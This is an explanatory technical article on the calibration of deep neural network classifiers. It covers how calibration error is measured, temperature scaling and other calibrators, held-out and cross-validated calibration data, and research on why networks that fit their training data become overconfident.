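# Whether held-out calibration sets and cross-validation protect deep networks against miscalibration from overfitting

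## What is calibration, and why is data set aside for it?

In machine learning, calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model states and how often the stated outcomes happen. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs or emails into classes, usually gives each class a probability, and the probability of the class it picks is its confidence. Take 100 predictions that all carry a confidence of 0.8. If 80 of them are correct, the classifier is calibrated at that level. The example comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper that renewed interest in the subject for deep networks. With only 65 correct the classifier would be overconfident, and with 90 correct underconfident. Perfect calibration means that for every p between 0 and 1,

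P(prediction is correct, given confidence p) = p.

Deep networks, which pass their input through many layers of adjustable weights, often become overconfident when trained until they fit the training labels almost perfectly. The usual remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training and use them afterwards to correct the network's predicted probabilities.

The idea of calibration is older than machine learning and comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a 1920 table by Hallenbeck that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, or 53 percent of them, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A single forecast could not have shown this, because a 45 percent chance of rain is compatible with either outcome. Calibration can only be measured over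 many cases with known outcomes, so even checking it requires labelled data.

Calibration matters because people act on predicted probabilities. Suppose a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed case. The best rule is then to raise the alarm only when the probability of a case exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If only 65% of the examples that the classifier scores at 0.8 are real cases, this rule raises far too many alarms, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

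### The top class or the whole vector

With more than two classes, calibration can mean several things. Suppose a classifier assigns the same vector of probabilities to each of 100 photographs, with 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.1 for fox. If 60 are cats, 10 are dogs and 30 are foxes, the confidence in the top class is right but the other two probabilities are wrong. This classifier has top-class calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues call confidence calibration. Full calibration would require 60 cats, 30 dogs and 10 foxes. Classwise calibration falls between the two. It requires the probabilities for each class to be calibrated separately, but doesn't require the vector as a whole to be right.

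Top-class calibration is often too weak. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) imagine a diagnosis system that gives a patient a 50 percent chance of a benign tumour, a 10 percent chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40 percent chance of something else from a long list. The patient cares about the 10 percent, but top-class calibration doesn't cover it. Kumar and colleagues noted that several earlier papers had proposed methods for many classes but measured calibration only for the top one, so a low reported error may apply only to the top class.

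### Logits and losses

The last layer of a network produces one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability to 0.87 but keeps the classes in the same order, so a network can become more confident without changing which class it predicts.

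Training requires a score that compares the predicted probabilities with the true labels. The log loss, also called cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class, averaged over the examples. For the predicted probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, which gives 0.18 and 1.33 in the same two cases. The Brier score never exceeds 2, but log loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate the average.

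Both are proper losses, meaning that their expected value is lowest when the stated probabilities are the true ones. For an event that happens 80 percent of the time, the expected log loss is 0.50 for a forecaster who states 0.8, 0.59 for one who states 0.6, and 0.93 for one who states 0.99. Exaggeration raises the expected loss, even though the forecaster who states 0.99 does better on four occasions out of five. This holds for averages over the whole population, but a network that can memorise the labels of a fixed training set can achieve a very low loss on it by giving every label a probability of 0.99 or more.

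### Measuring the gap

The definition of calibration asks for the accuracy at each exact level of confidence, and a network's confidences are so finely graded that hardly any value occurs twice. The standard way round this is to group predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, weighted by their size:

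ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where n_m of the n predictions fall in bin m, acc(m) is the share of them that are correct and conf(m) is their average confidence. Here is an invented case with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
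| 0.8 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.11. Average confidence over all 100 predictions is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.74, a difference of 0.07. The ECE is larger because the underconfidence in the first bin does not cancel the overconfidence in the other two.

Errors within a bin do cancel, though, which lowers the estimate. Kumar and colleagues proved that, given unlimited data, binning never raises a model's measured calibration error. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one network's error was about 0.02 when measured with fifteen bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Small samples raise the estimate. If a model makes ten predictions at a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.8, often seven or nine will be correct, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy from chance alone is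 about 0.10. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and drew 200 predictions at a time; the binned ECE was usually well above zero. They also found that the bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, which is a problem because those are the models a successful correction produces.

More bins reduce the cancelling but increase the noise. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived an upper bound on the total bias for binary classifiers. The number of bins that minimises this bound grows as the cube root of the number of test examples. With that many bins, the bound shrinks as the inverse cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much test data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025)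 covers the many alternatives to ECE.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A second weakness of ECE, which more data can't fix, is that it doesn't measure how informative predictions are. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has an ECE of zero, even though the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

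A second forecaster says 90 percent on half of the days and 0 percent on the other half. It rains on 60 percent of the days in the first group and on none in the second. This forecaster is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.15, but is still more useful than the one who always states the base rate, and has a lower Brier score (0.33 against 0.42). The overconfidence is also easy to correct. Replacing every 90 percent forecast with 60 percent lowers the Brier score to 0.24.

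For any proper loss, the expected loss is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. The calibration error is the loss due to the gap between the stated probability and the true frequency among cases given that probability. The refinement error is the loss that remains once every stated probability is replaced by that frequency. In the example, the second forecaster's 0.33 consists of 0.09 calibration error and 0.24 refinement error, and the first forecaster's 0.42 is all refinement error. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) proves that the refinement error equals the lowest expected loss that any relabelling of the model's outputs can reach. In a small three-class example from Silva Filho and colleagues, a log loss of 1.12 consists of 0.29 calibration error and 0.83 refinement error.

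Relabelling can remove the first part but can never reduce the second, and it can make the second worse if it gives the same label to cases that the model had told apart. For example, replacing all of a network's outputs with the base rate would "calibrate" it, bringing the ECE to roughly zero, but would throw away everything the network learned. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of correction methods, ranks the methods by how far they lower a proper loss on test data. This comparison works because the network stays the same before and after correction. It is unreliable between two different networks because the worse calibrated model can have the lower Brier score if it is much better at telling the classes apart, according to the *Probability calibration* guide for the Python library scikit-learn.

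### The main calibrators

A calibrator is a function that maps a trained network's outputs to corrected probabilities. The network's weights stay frozen, and only the calibrator's few parameters have to be learned from data.

Platt scaling is the oldest of the common calibration methods for two-class problems. It multiplies the raw score z by a number a, adds a number b, and passes the result through the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−(az + b))). John Platt devised it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are distances rather than probabilities.

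Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced as a calibrator in 2017, divides all logits by one number T before the softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + … + exp(z_K / T)).

Practitioners choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out data. A T above 1 lowers confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. For example, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the top probability from 0.67 to 0.51. Accuracy stays the same because T doesn't change which class ranks first.

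Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and offset. Matrix scaling lets each corrected logit depend on all the original ones, through a full K × K matrix plus K offsets. It therefore has 110 parameters to fit for ten classes and about a million for ImageNet's thousand, while temperature scaling has one.

The remaining two methods assume no formula for the shape of the correction. Histogram binning sorts the held-out predictions into bins and replaces each probability with the share of positive cases in its bin. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error against the labels, so it learns its bin edges from the data. Both methods give one value to a whole range of predictions, and this merging can raise the refinement error. Both are also designed for two classes. For more classes, it is common to fit one calibrator per class against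 all the others and rescale the results to sum to one.

### Four uses of labelled data

A calibrator has to learn from examples where the network behaves as it will on new inputs. The training examples are a poor choice because a network that has fitted their labels classifies nearly all of them correctly, so its high confidence looks justified.

Practitioners split labelled data into four sets. They fit the network's weights on a training set, choose the stopping point and settings on a validation set, fit the calibrator on a calibration set, and measure the result on a test set used for nothing else. This split assumes that all four sets come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will later receive.

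In practice, researchers often use three sets instead of four. Guo and colleagues wrote that the set used to choose the settings can also be used for calibration. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, they used 45,000 for training, 5,000 for both validation and calibration, and 10,000 for testing. In the 2025 paper, Berta and colleagues split each of their tabular datasets into 64 percent for training, 16 percent for deciding when to stop training, choosing settings and calibrating, and 20 percent for testing. Much of the literature therefore uses "validation set" for data that is also used to fit the calibrator. Software does not always keep training data out of the calibration set either. When a user gives scikit-learn a model that is already fitted, the user has to make sure the calibration data contains none of the model's training examples.

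Holding out data leaves less for training, which matters most when data is scarce. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Guo and colleagues trained on 5,994 images and held out 2,897 for validation and calibration, separate from the test set. The held-out images were about a third of those that could have been used for training, and the network was left with roughly 30 training images per species.

K-fold cross-validation is the standard way to avoid paying that price outright. One cuts the labelled data, without the test set, into K equal parts and trains K models, each on all the parts but one. Each model then predicts the part it has not seen. With K = 3 the plan looks like this:

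| | Part A | Part B | Part C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | predict | train | train |
| Model 2 | train | predict | train |
| Model 3 | train | train | predict |

Every column contains "predict" once, so every example gets one out-of-fold prediction, made by a model that did not train on it. With 9,000 examples, each model trains on 6,000, and all 9,000 predictions can be used for calibration. A single split with the same training size would leave 3,000 examples for calibration.

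Platt proposed this three-part scheme along with his calibrator. Silva Filho and colleagues describe how each model gets its own calibrator, fitted to its predictions on the part of the data it wasn't trained on. A new input goes through all three pairs of model and calibrator, and the resulting probabilities are averaged. The extra work was modest for a support vector machine in 1999, but a deep network requires three full training runs instead of one, and all three networks have to be kept and run afterwards.

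## How does a network that fits its training data perfectly become overconfident?

A network classifies a training example correctly once the true class has the highest logit, but the log loss keeps falling as the probability of that class moves closer to 1. A network that has fitted every training label can therefore still lower its loss by enlarging its weights, which enlarges its logits and raises its confidence without changing its predictions. This does no harm on the training data, where every prediction is correct, but the network still misclassifies some new examples, and it now does so with near-certainty.

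### An example with two classes

Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies every training example and 95 percent of new ones. For simplicity, suppose also that it has the same confidence in every prediction. At a confidence of 0.95, it is perfectly calibrated on new data, and its training loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.051. Further training can reduce that loss to 0.001 by raising every confidence to 0.999.

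The test loss goes the other way. The new examples that the network gets right cost as little as the training examples. For each of the others, the probability left over for the true class shrinks from 0.05 to 0.001:

confidence 0.95: 0.95 × 0.0513 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.199

confidence 0.999: 0.95 × 0.0010 + 0.05 × 6.908 = 0.346

The next table extends the example in both directions. The logit gap is the difference between the two logits.

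| Confidence | Logit gap | Training loss | Test loss | Training ECE | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.223 | 0.292 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 0.346 | 0.001 | 0.049 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.000001 | 0.691 | 0.000001 | 0.050 |

With m for the logit gap, the test loss is

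ln(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.05 m.

The first term is the training loss, which tends to zero. The second comes from the 5 percent of mistakes and grows without limit. Their sum is lowest where 1/(1 + exp(m)) = 0.05, at a confidence of 0.95. The training loss has no such minimum. Both training columns improve all the way down the table, so nothing in the training data identifies the row where the network was calibrated. In that row, the network looks underconfident on its training examples, with a training ECE of 0.05.

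Raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.999 is the same as multiplying both logits by 2.35. A temperature of 2.35 would reverse the change exactly, but only because the example has a single level of confidence.

Real networks have many levels of confidence, and both their predictions and the scale of their logits change during training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, separate these two effects for any number of classes by writing each example's logits as a common scale γ times a normalised vector. The predicted class depends only on the normalised vector, while the confidence also depends on γ. When γ grows and the vectors stay fixed, the loss on a correctly classified example falls towards zero. The loss on a misclassified example eventually rises linearly with γ, with a slope equal to the gap between the normalised logits of the top class and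 the true class. The damage from scaling therefore depends on how many mistakes a network makes and how large this gap is for each one. In the two-class example, the term 0.05 m represents this damage.

### Why the weights keep growing

The simplest case is logistic regression, a model with a single linear layer. Suppose some weights classify every training example correctly. Adding a small multiple of these weights to any others raises the score of the true class on every example, which lowers the loss on each. The loss therefore has no minimum at any finite weights, so gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, never converges.

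It does settle on a direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin solution, the separator that keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible, and the remainder ρ(t) grows at most like log log t. The size of the weights grows like log t and the training loss shrinks like 1/t. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the leading term doubles and the training loss falls by a factor of about a thousand. A new example on the wrong side of the final boundary has a logit that grows in proportion to the weights, so its loss also grows like log t.

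The same theorem gives a reason to keep training. The direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction at a rate of about 1/log t, far more slowly than the loss approaches zero. The classifier can therefore still improve when the training loss is already tiny, and Soudry and colleagues point out that it can do so even while the validation loss is rising.

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin results to homogeneous deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a factor multiplies its logits by a fixed power of that factor. Common fully connected and convolutional networks are homogeneous if they have no bias terms. In such a network with ten layers, the power is ten, so increasing every weight by 9 percent multiplies the logits by about 2.4.

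In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) examined the gradients in small networks trained on tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100 percent training accuracy, the gradients aligned strongly with the direction that only scales the logits. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the logits kept growing until they reached the limits of computer arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, once the top logit exceeds the others by about 16, their terms are lost to rounding in the softmax sum and the computed loss is exactly zero.

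Prieto and colleagues also built an optimizer that removes this scaling component from each gradient. Hedges later tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 10 percent of the labels (*Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, 2025). Networks trained this way were as accurate as ordinarily trained ones, but had lower test loss and were less overconfident. This is better evidence than a correlation between weight size and overconfidence because the intervention acts on the suspected cause without changing accuracy, though the result comes from only one small image dataset.

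### Why test ECE approaches the test error

As the logits scale up, the probability of the top class tends to 1 for every input, new or old, unless two classes are exactly tied. All predictions end up in the highest confidence bin. The average confidence in that bin tends to 1 and its accuracy is the accuracy on the whole test set, so

test ECE → |test accuracy − 1| = test error.

In the limit, the number of bins doesn't affect the ECE. Before the limit, if all predictions fall in one bin with confidence at least 1 − ε, and ε is smaller than the test error, then the ECE is between the test error minus ε and the test error.

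On the training set, where the network fits every label, each bin has an accuracy of 1, so the ECE is 1 minus the average confidence and approaches zero as the confidences approach 1. The calibration generalization gap, the difference between the ECE on training data and on new data, therefore also tends to the test error.

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE can't exceed its error rate, whereas its log loss has no upper limit. Such a network with 3 percent error has an ECE of at most 0.03, even if it makes all its mistakes at a confidence of 0.999999. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a very accurate network's confidences are reliable. Log loss can distinguish a network with reliable confidences from one that makes these extreme mistakes, because each such mistake has a loss of 13.8.

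### Log loss overfits while accuracy improves

Guo and colleagues observed the mechanism in 2017. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, an image classifier whose blocks each add their output to their input, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the learning rate tenfold, and test error and test loss both dropped immediately. For the rest of training, test loss rose as the network overfitted, while test error kept falling, from 29 to 27 percent. They concluded that the network "learns better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

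Practitioners care about test error and often keep training while test loss rises. If they then pick the final network by its accuracy, they will pick an overconfident one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) attributes the miscalibration of image classifiers to this practice.

Guo and colleagues found that expected calibration error (ECE) grew substantially with the depth and width of a ResNet. It fell with stronger weight decay, well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim causality, but the weight decay result closely fits the mechanism, which requires the weights to grow, because weight decay limits that growth.

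In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the test loss separately for correctly and incorrectly classified images. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the average test loss rose markedly, and so did the test expected calibration error (ECE). The whole rise in loss came from the misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling, because the network became more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones.

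The network became overconfident because training kept raising its confidence after it had learned the training labels. By epoch 300 it classified every training image correctly, but the loss could still fall if its confidence rose. Between epochs 300 and 350, some of the images still in lower confidence bins moved into the highest bin.

To test the role of the weights, Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same kind of network with focal loss, which multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the true class and γ is a setting chosen in advance. The factor shrinks as p approaches 1, so examples the network already classifies confidently contribute little to the updates. The last-layer weights of the focal-loss networks were larger than those of the log-loss network at first, but the order reversed between epochs 150 and 250, about when the log-loss network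 became miscalibrated. A network trained with a version of focal loss that adapts γ to each example ended with an ECE of 1.55 percent, compared with 4.35 percent for the log-loss network. Their test errors were almost the same, at 4.98 and 4.95 percent.

They also included a toy model with two weights. Log loss and focal loss led to the same boundary between the classes, but the model trained with log loss had much larger weights and made nearly all its mistakes at confidences above 0.9. This shows that the size of the weights can change without changing the predicted classes. The example doesn't illustrate perfect fitting, because a straight line can't perfectly fit a training set in which 10 percent of the labels have been flipped.

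Their measurements also show how near ordinary networks come to the limit derived above. The figures below are for log loss, before any correction.

| Dataset | Network | Test error (%) | Test ECE (%) | ECE as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 5.00 | 4.52 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 4.95 | 4.35 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-121 | 24.52 | 20.98 | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 23.30 | 17.52 | 75% |
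| 20 Newsgroups (text) | convolutional network | 26.68 | 17.92 | 67% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (text) | Tree-LSTM | 12.85 | 7.37 | 57% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 49.81 | 15.32 | 31% |

On CIFAR-10, the networks had gone about nine tenths of the way to the limit, at which a network reports a confidence of 1 for every prediction. The Tiny-ImageNet network, which trained for 100 epochs instead of 350, stopped far short of the limit, although its ECE of 15 percent is still large. The limit is therefore a good guide only for long training on small datasets.

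*Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) tracked test predictions over 350 epochs and found the same pattern in networks trained with log loss, which often ended with confidence near 100 percent even when their predictions were wrong.

### Repeated examples and fresh ones

In all these experiments, the network trains on the same images hundreds of times. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) compared this with training that never repeats an image. They used only the cars and trucks from CIFAR-5m, a set of millions of synthetic images made by a generative model in the style of CIFAR-10. One vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, trained on 10,000 images for 100 epochs. Another trained on a million different images, once each. Counting repeats, both processed a million images, so the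 comparison isolates the effect of repetition fairly well.

With repeated images, the ECE was below 0.05 on both training and test images before batch 1,000, so the network's confidences were about right even though its test error was still above 20 percent. By batch 992, it was making most of its predictions at confidences of 0.9 or more, and the test ECE had begun to rise while the test error was still falling. By batch 4,032, training error and training ECE were close to zero, and the test ECE was close to the test error. With fresh images, the test ECE stayed low throughout.

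Carrell and colleagues also trained eight networks on sets of 500 to 10,000 images, repeated during training. Networks with less data had higher final test error, and their ECE rose roughly linearly with that error. When the fresh-data network had similar test errors during its training, its ECE was about 0.05 or less over a wide range of those errors. High error alone therefore doesn't produce overconfidence. This compares finished networks with an unfinished one, but Carrell and colleagues report similar results for fresh-data networks at the end of training.

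They organised these results with a simple inequality:

TestECE ≤ TrainECE + |TestECE − TrainECE|.

It holds for any two numbers, so it has no content until something is known about the terms on the right. Carrell and colleagues made two empirical claims about them, for networks trained with log loss:

1. The training ECE is close to zero in most settings, for models large and small, and throughout training.
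2. The calibration generalization gap is no larger than the ordinary generalization gap, |TestError − TrainError|.

Together the claims imply that a network with about the same error on training and test data is well calibrated. This would explain why more data, stronger augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and stronger regularization all tend to improve calibration, since each narrows the generalization gap. The second claim held for six families of networks, including ResNets, vision transformers and the much older AlexNet. It also held in a version with ten classes and 25,000 training images. At the end of training the two gaps should be almost equal, because both approach the test error.

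Both claims are observations, not theorems. Carrell and colleagues say that neither is universally true, that they can't yet define "most" settings or "close to zero" precisely, and that the exact scope is an open question. Their main experiments used synthetic images and no augmentation. The second claim gives only an upper bound, so a network with a wide generalization gap may still be well calibrated. When the first claim fails, a narrow gap doesn't guarantee good calibration, and a network may be overconfident for reasons other than overfitting.

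### A theorem for logistic regression

For one model, theory now covers both the calibrated early stage and the overconfident end. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, assume that the inputs x follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ and that a true set of weights w* generates the labels y, which are +1 or −1:

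P(y | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−y x·w*)).

The labels are noisy, so even someone who knew w* would misclassify a constant share of new examples. The inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, so some set of weights fits every training label, including the noisy ones. Wu and colleagues measure calibration error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the true probability for each input. This measure is stricter than ECE, and the forecaster who always states the base rate would fail it.

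The positive result concerns gradient descent that stops early, with a small enough step size. Keep only the k directions of the input that contribute most to the true model, and call the corresponding part of the true weights w*_k. Stop at the first step at which the training loss is no higher than the training loss of w*_k. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − δ, the expected log loss then exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

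√( max{1, tr(Σ) ‖w*_k‖²} · ln²(n/δ) / n ) + (the share of the signal outside the k directions).

If k grows slowly enough with n, both terms go to zero. The calibration error is at most half of this excess loss, so it goes to zero too. The bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, and a model with far more weights than examples can still end up calibrated.

If gradient descent never stops, the weights grow without limit in a fixed direction, as Soudry and colleagues showed. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected log loss on new data then tends to infinity, and that the calibration error stays above exp(−c‖w*‖_Σ), where c is a constant and ‖w*‖_Σ measures the strength of the true signal. As the weights grow, the model's predicted probability tends to 0 or 1 for almost every input, while the true probability lies in between. If the true probability is 0.8 and the model predicts 1,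 the squared error is 0.04, however long training continues. The ECE also stays positive because it tends to the test error, which label noise keeps above zero.

A practitioner can't compute the stopping time in the theorem, because finding it requires the true weights w*. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time. It proves that gradient descent passes through a calibrated model, but not that choosing the stopping time with a validation set will find that model. The calibration result also requires the labels to follow a logistic model. When they don't, a bound on the log loss still holds but no longer implies calibration.

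In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, error and log loss on new data both got worse once the model began to fit every label. Wu and colleagues also prove that, for some problems of this kind, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error, while early stopping needs only polynomially many. In the CIFAR-100 experiment by Guo and colleagues, perfect fitting improved accuracy instead, but it made the model overconfident there too.

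### Near-zero training ECE with the Muon optimizer

The choice of optimizer affects the gap between training and test ECE. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) tracked both during training on CIFAR-10, first in a small network with two hidden layers. One optimizer they used, Muon, rescales every update so that all directions in the weights contribute about equally. With Muon, the training ECE fell close to zero while the test ECE stayed high.

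They explain this with the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Once a network with K classes has fitted every training label, the training ECE lies between Q/K and (K − 1)Q, where Q is the average of exp(−margin) over the training examples. For an example with a margin of 10, exp(−margin) is only about 0.00005. Muon produces unusually large training margins, and so an unusually small training ECE. A misclassified test example has a negative margin, and nothing in training increases it.

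The same experiments qualify the first claim of Carrell and colleagues. With ordinary gradient descent, the training ECE started low, rose in the middle of training and later fell again, so it didn't stay close to zero throughout.

Morosini and colleagues then trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with four optimizers. AdamW is a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight, and SAM searches for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

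| Optimizer | Training accuracy (%) | Training ECE | Test accuracy (%) | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 100.0 | 0.000 | 75.2 | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0 | 0.000 | 80.7 | 0.061 |
| Muon | 99.5 | 0.003 | 80.3 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0 | 0.006 | 85.0 | 0.020 |

Muon is not an outlier in this larger network, and plain stochastic gradient descent did worse. The test ECEs are also well below the test errors, perhaps partly because Morosini and colleagues took the test figures at the step with the best validation result, before overconfidence had fully developed. These are small networks trained on one dataset, and the ranking of the optimizers may not hold for other networks or datasets. Even so, choosing among the four by training ECE would have favored stochastic gradient descent or AdamW and put SAM last, although SAM had by far the lowest ECE on new data.

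## Is overfitting the only cause, and do today's large models suffer from it?

A model can be overconfident without fitting its training labels perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues proved this in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) for logistic regression with a correctly specified model and far more examples than parameters. Large language models are mostly well calibrated after pretraining, despite their size. They often become overconfident in later stages of training, and overfitting causes only part of this.

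### A correct model with ample data

Bai and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs with d features and labels that follow a logistic model with true weights w*. The number of examples, n, is much larger than d. Because the labels are noisy, no weights fit all of them, and the training loss has a minimum at some finite weights ŵ. Bai and colleagues study the model at this minimum, without regularization, as n and d grow in a fixed ratio. For every predicted probability p between 0.5 and 1, they prove that p exceeds the true frequency by approximately

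C_p × d/n,

where C_p is positive and the approximation improves as d/n shrinks. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it.

The cause is the estimation error in ŵ. Almost all of this error is perpendicular to w*, because only one of the d directions runs along w*. The error lengthens the weight vector, which enlarges the logits. It also turns the vector away from w*, so inputs with the same fitted logit have different true logits. This variation lowers the average true probability, because the logistic function flattens above zero. Raising a logit from 2 to 3 adds 0.07 to the probability, but lowering it from 2 to 1 subtracts 0.15.

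For example, suppose w* has length 2 and the error has length 1 and is perpendicular to w*. Inputs with a predicted probability of 0.9 have a fitted logit of 2.20. Their true logits average 4/(4 + 1) of that, or 1.76, which corresponds to a probability of 0.85. The true logits also vary around this average with a standard deviation of 0.89, which lowers the true frequency to 0.82.

The factor d/n comes from the size of the error. Each of the d weights contributes a squared error of order 1/n, so the squared length of the whole error is proportional to d/n. When the error is small, both effects are proportional to this squared length.

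In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, the model was overconfident at every sample size, and most at the smallest. Bai and colleagues also fitted a linear classifier to 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs from five classes. It was overconfident too, although photographs are not Gaussian and their labels don't follow a logistic model.

### A function that produces underconfidence

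The logistic function is one of many that can turn a score into a probability. For a general function σ of this kind, with a loss chosen to match it, Bai and colleagues derive the overconfidence at a predicted probability p = σ(z) as approximately

(d/n) × [a z σ′(z) − ½ b σ″(z)],

where a and b are positive constants that depend on σ and on the length of w*. The first term is always positive for z above zero. The second depends on the curvature σ″. The logistic function is concave above zero, so σ″ is negative there and both terms produce overconfidence.

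A function that is convex at small positive scores can reverse the sign. The counterexample is very close to

σ(z) = ½ + (z − sin z) / 4π for z between −2π and 2π,

with σ equal to 0 below that range and 1 above it. This function is almost flat around zero and then steepens, so variation in the true scores raises the average probability instead of lowering it. The simulated model was underconfident, but only at predicted probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51. No function of this kind can make the model underconfident at every level, because a function that rises towards 1 must eventually flatten out. Overconfidence is therefore the usual outcome in these models, but not a mathematical necessity.

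The theorem shows that a model can become overconfident without having more parameters than examples. It doesn't rule out overfitting in the wider sense of fitting the accidents of a sample, because the error in ŵ comes entirely from the limited number of examples. It also doesn't explain why a deep network's overconfidence rises late in training. The logits of a network that has fitted every label can keep growing, whereas in Bai and colleagues' setting they stop growing once training has converged, because the best weights are finite.

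### Training on each example once

A network that never trains on the same example twice avoids most of this growth. It predicts each example's label before learning from it, so the training loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data. The network also makes mistakes on training examples as often as on new ones.

If the earlier two-class network, which is right on 95 percent of new examples, sees only fresh examples in training, 5 percent of its training predictions are wrong as well. The training loss is then lowest at a confidence of 0.95, and gradient descent lowers the confidence whenever it goes higher. This explains why the network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh synthetic images stayed well calibrated.

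A single pass through the data closes the gap between training and new data, but the network can still be miscalibrated on both. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proves that a model's confidences are perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment based on confidence alone would lower its expected log loss. If a model is right on only 60 percent of the questions it answers with 70 percent confidence, lowering its confidence on those questions to 60 percent would reduce the loss. Training should find this improvement if it is easy for the model to learn, but this is a conjecture, and only weaker versions have been proved.

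### Pre-trained models

By 2021, larger image classifiers were no longer worse calibrated in general, unlike the networks Guo and colleagues had studied. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues compared recent image models in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) and found no general trend for newer or more accurate models to be worse calibrated. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Model size and the amount of pre-training didn't fully explain the differences between model families, so Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture was a major factor.

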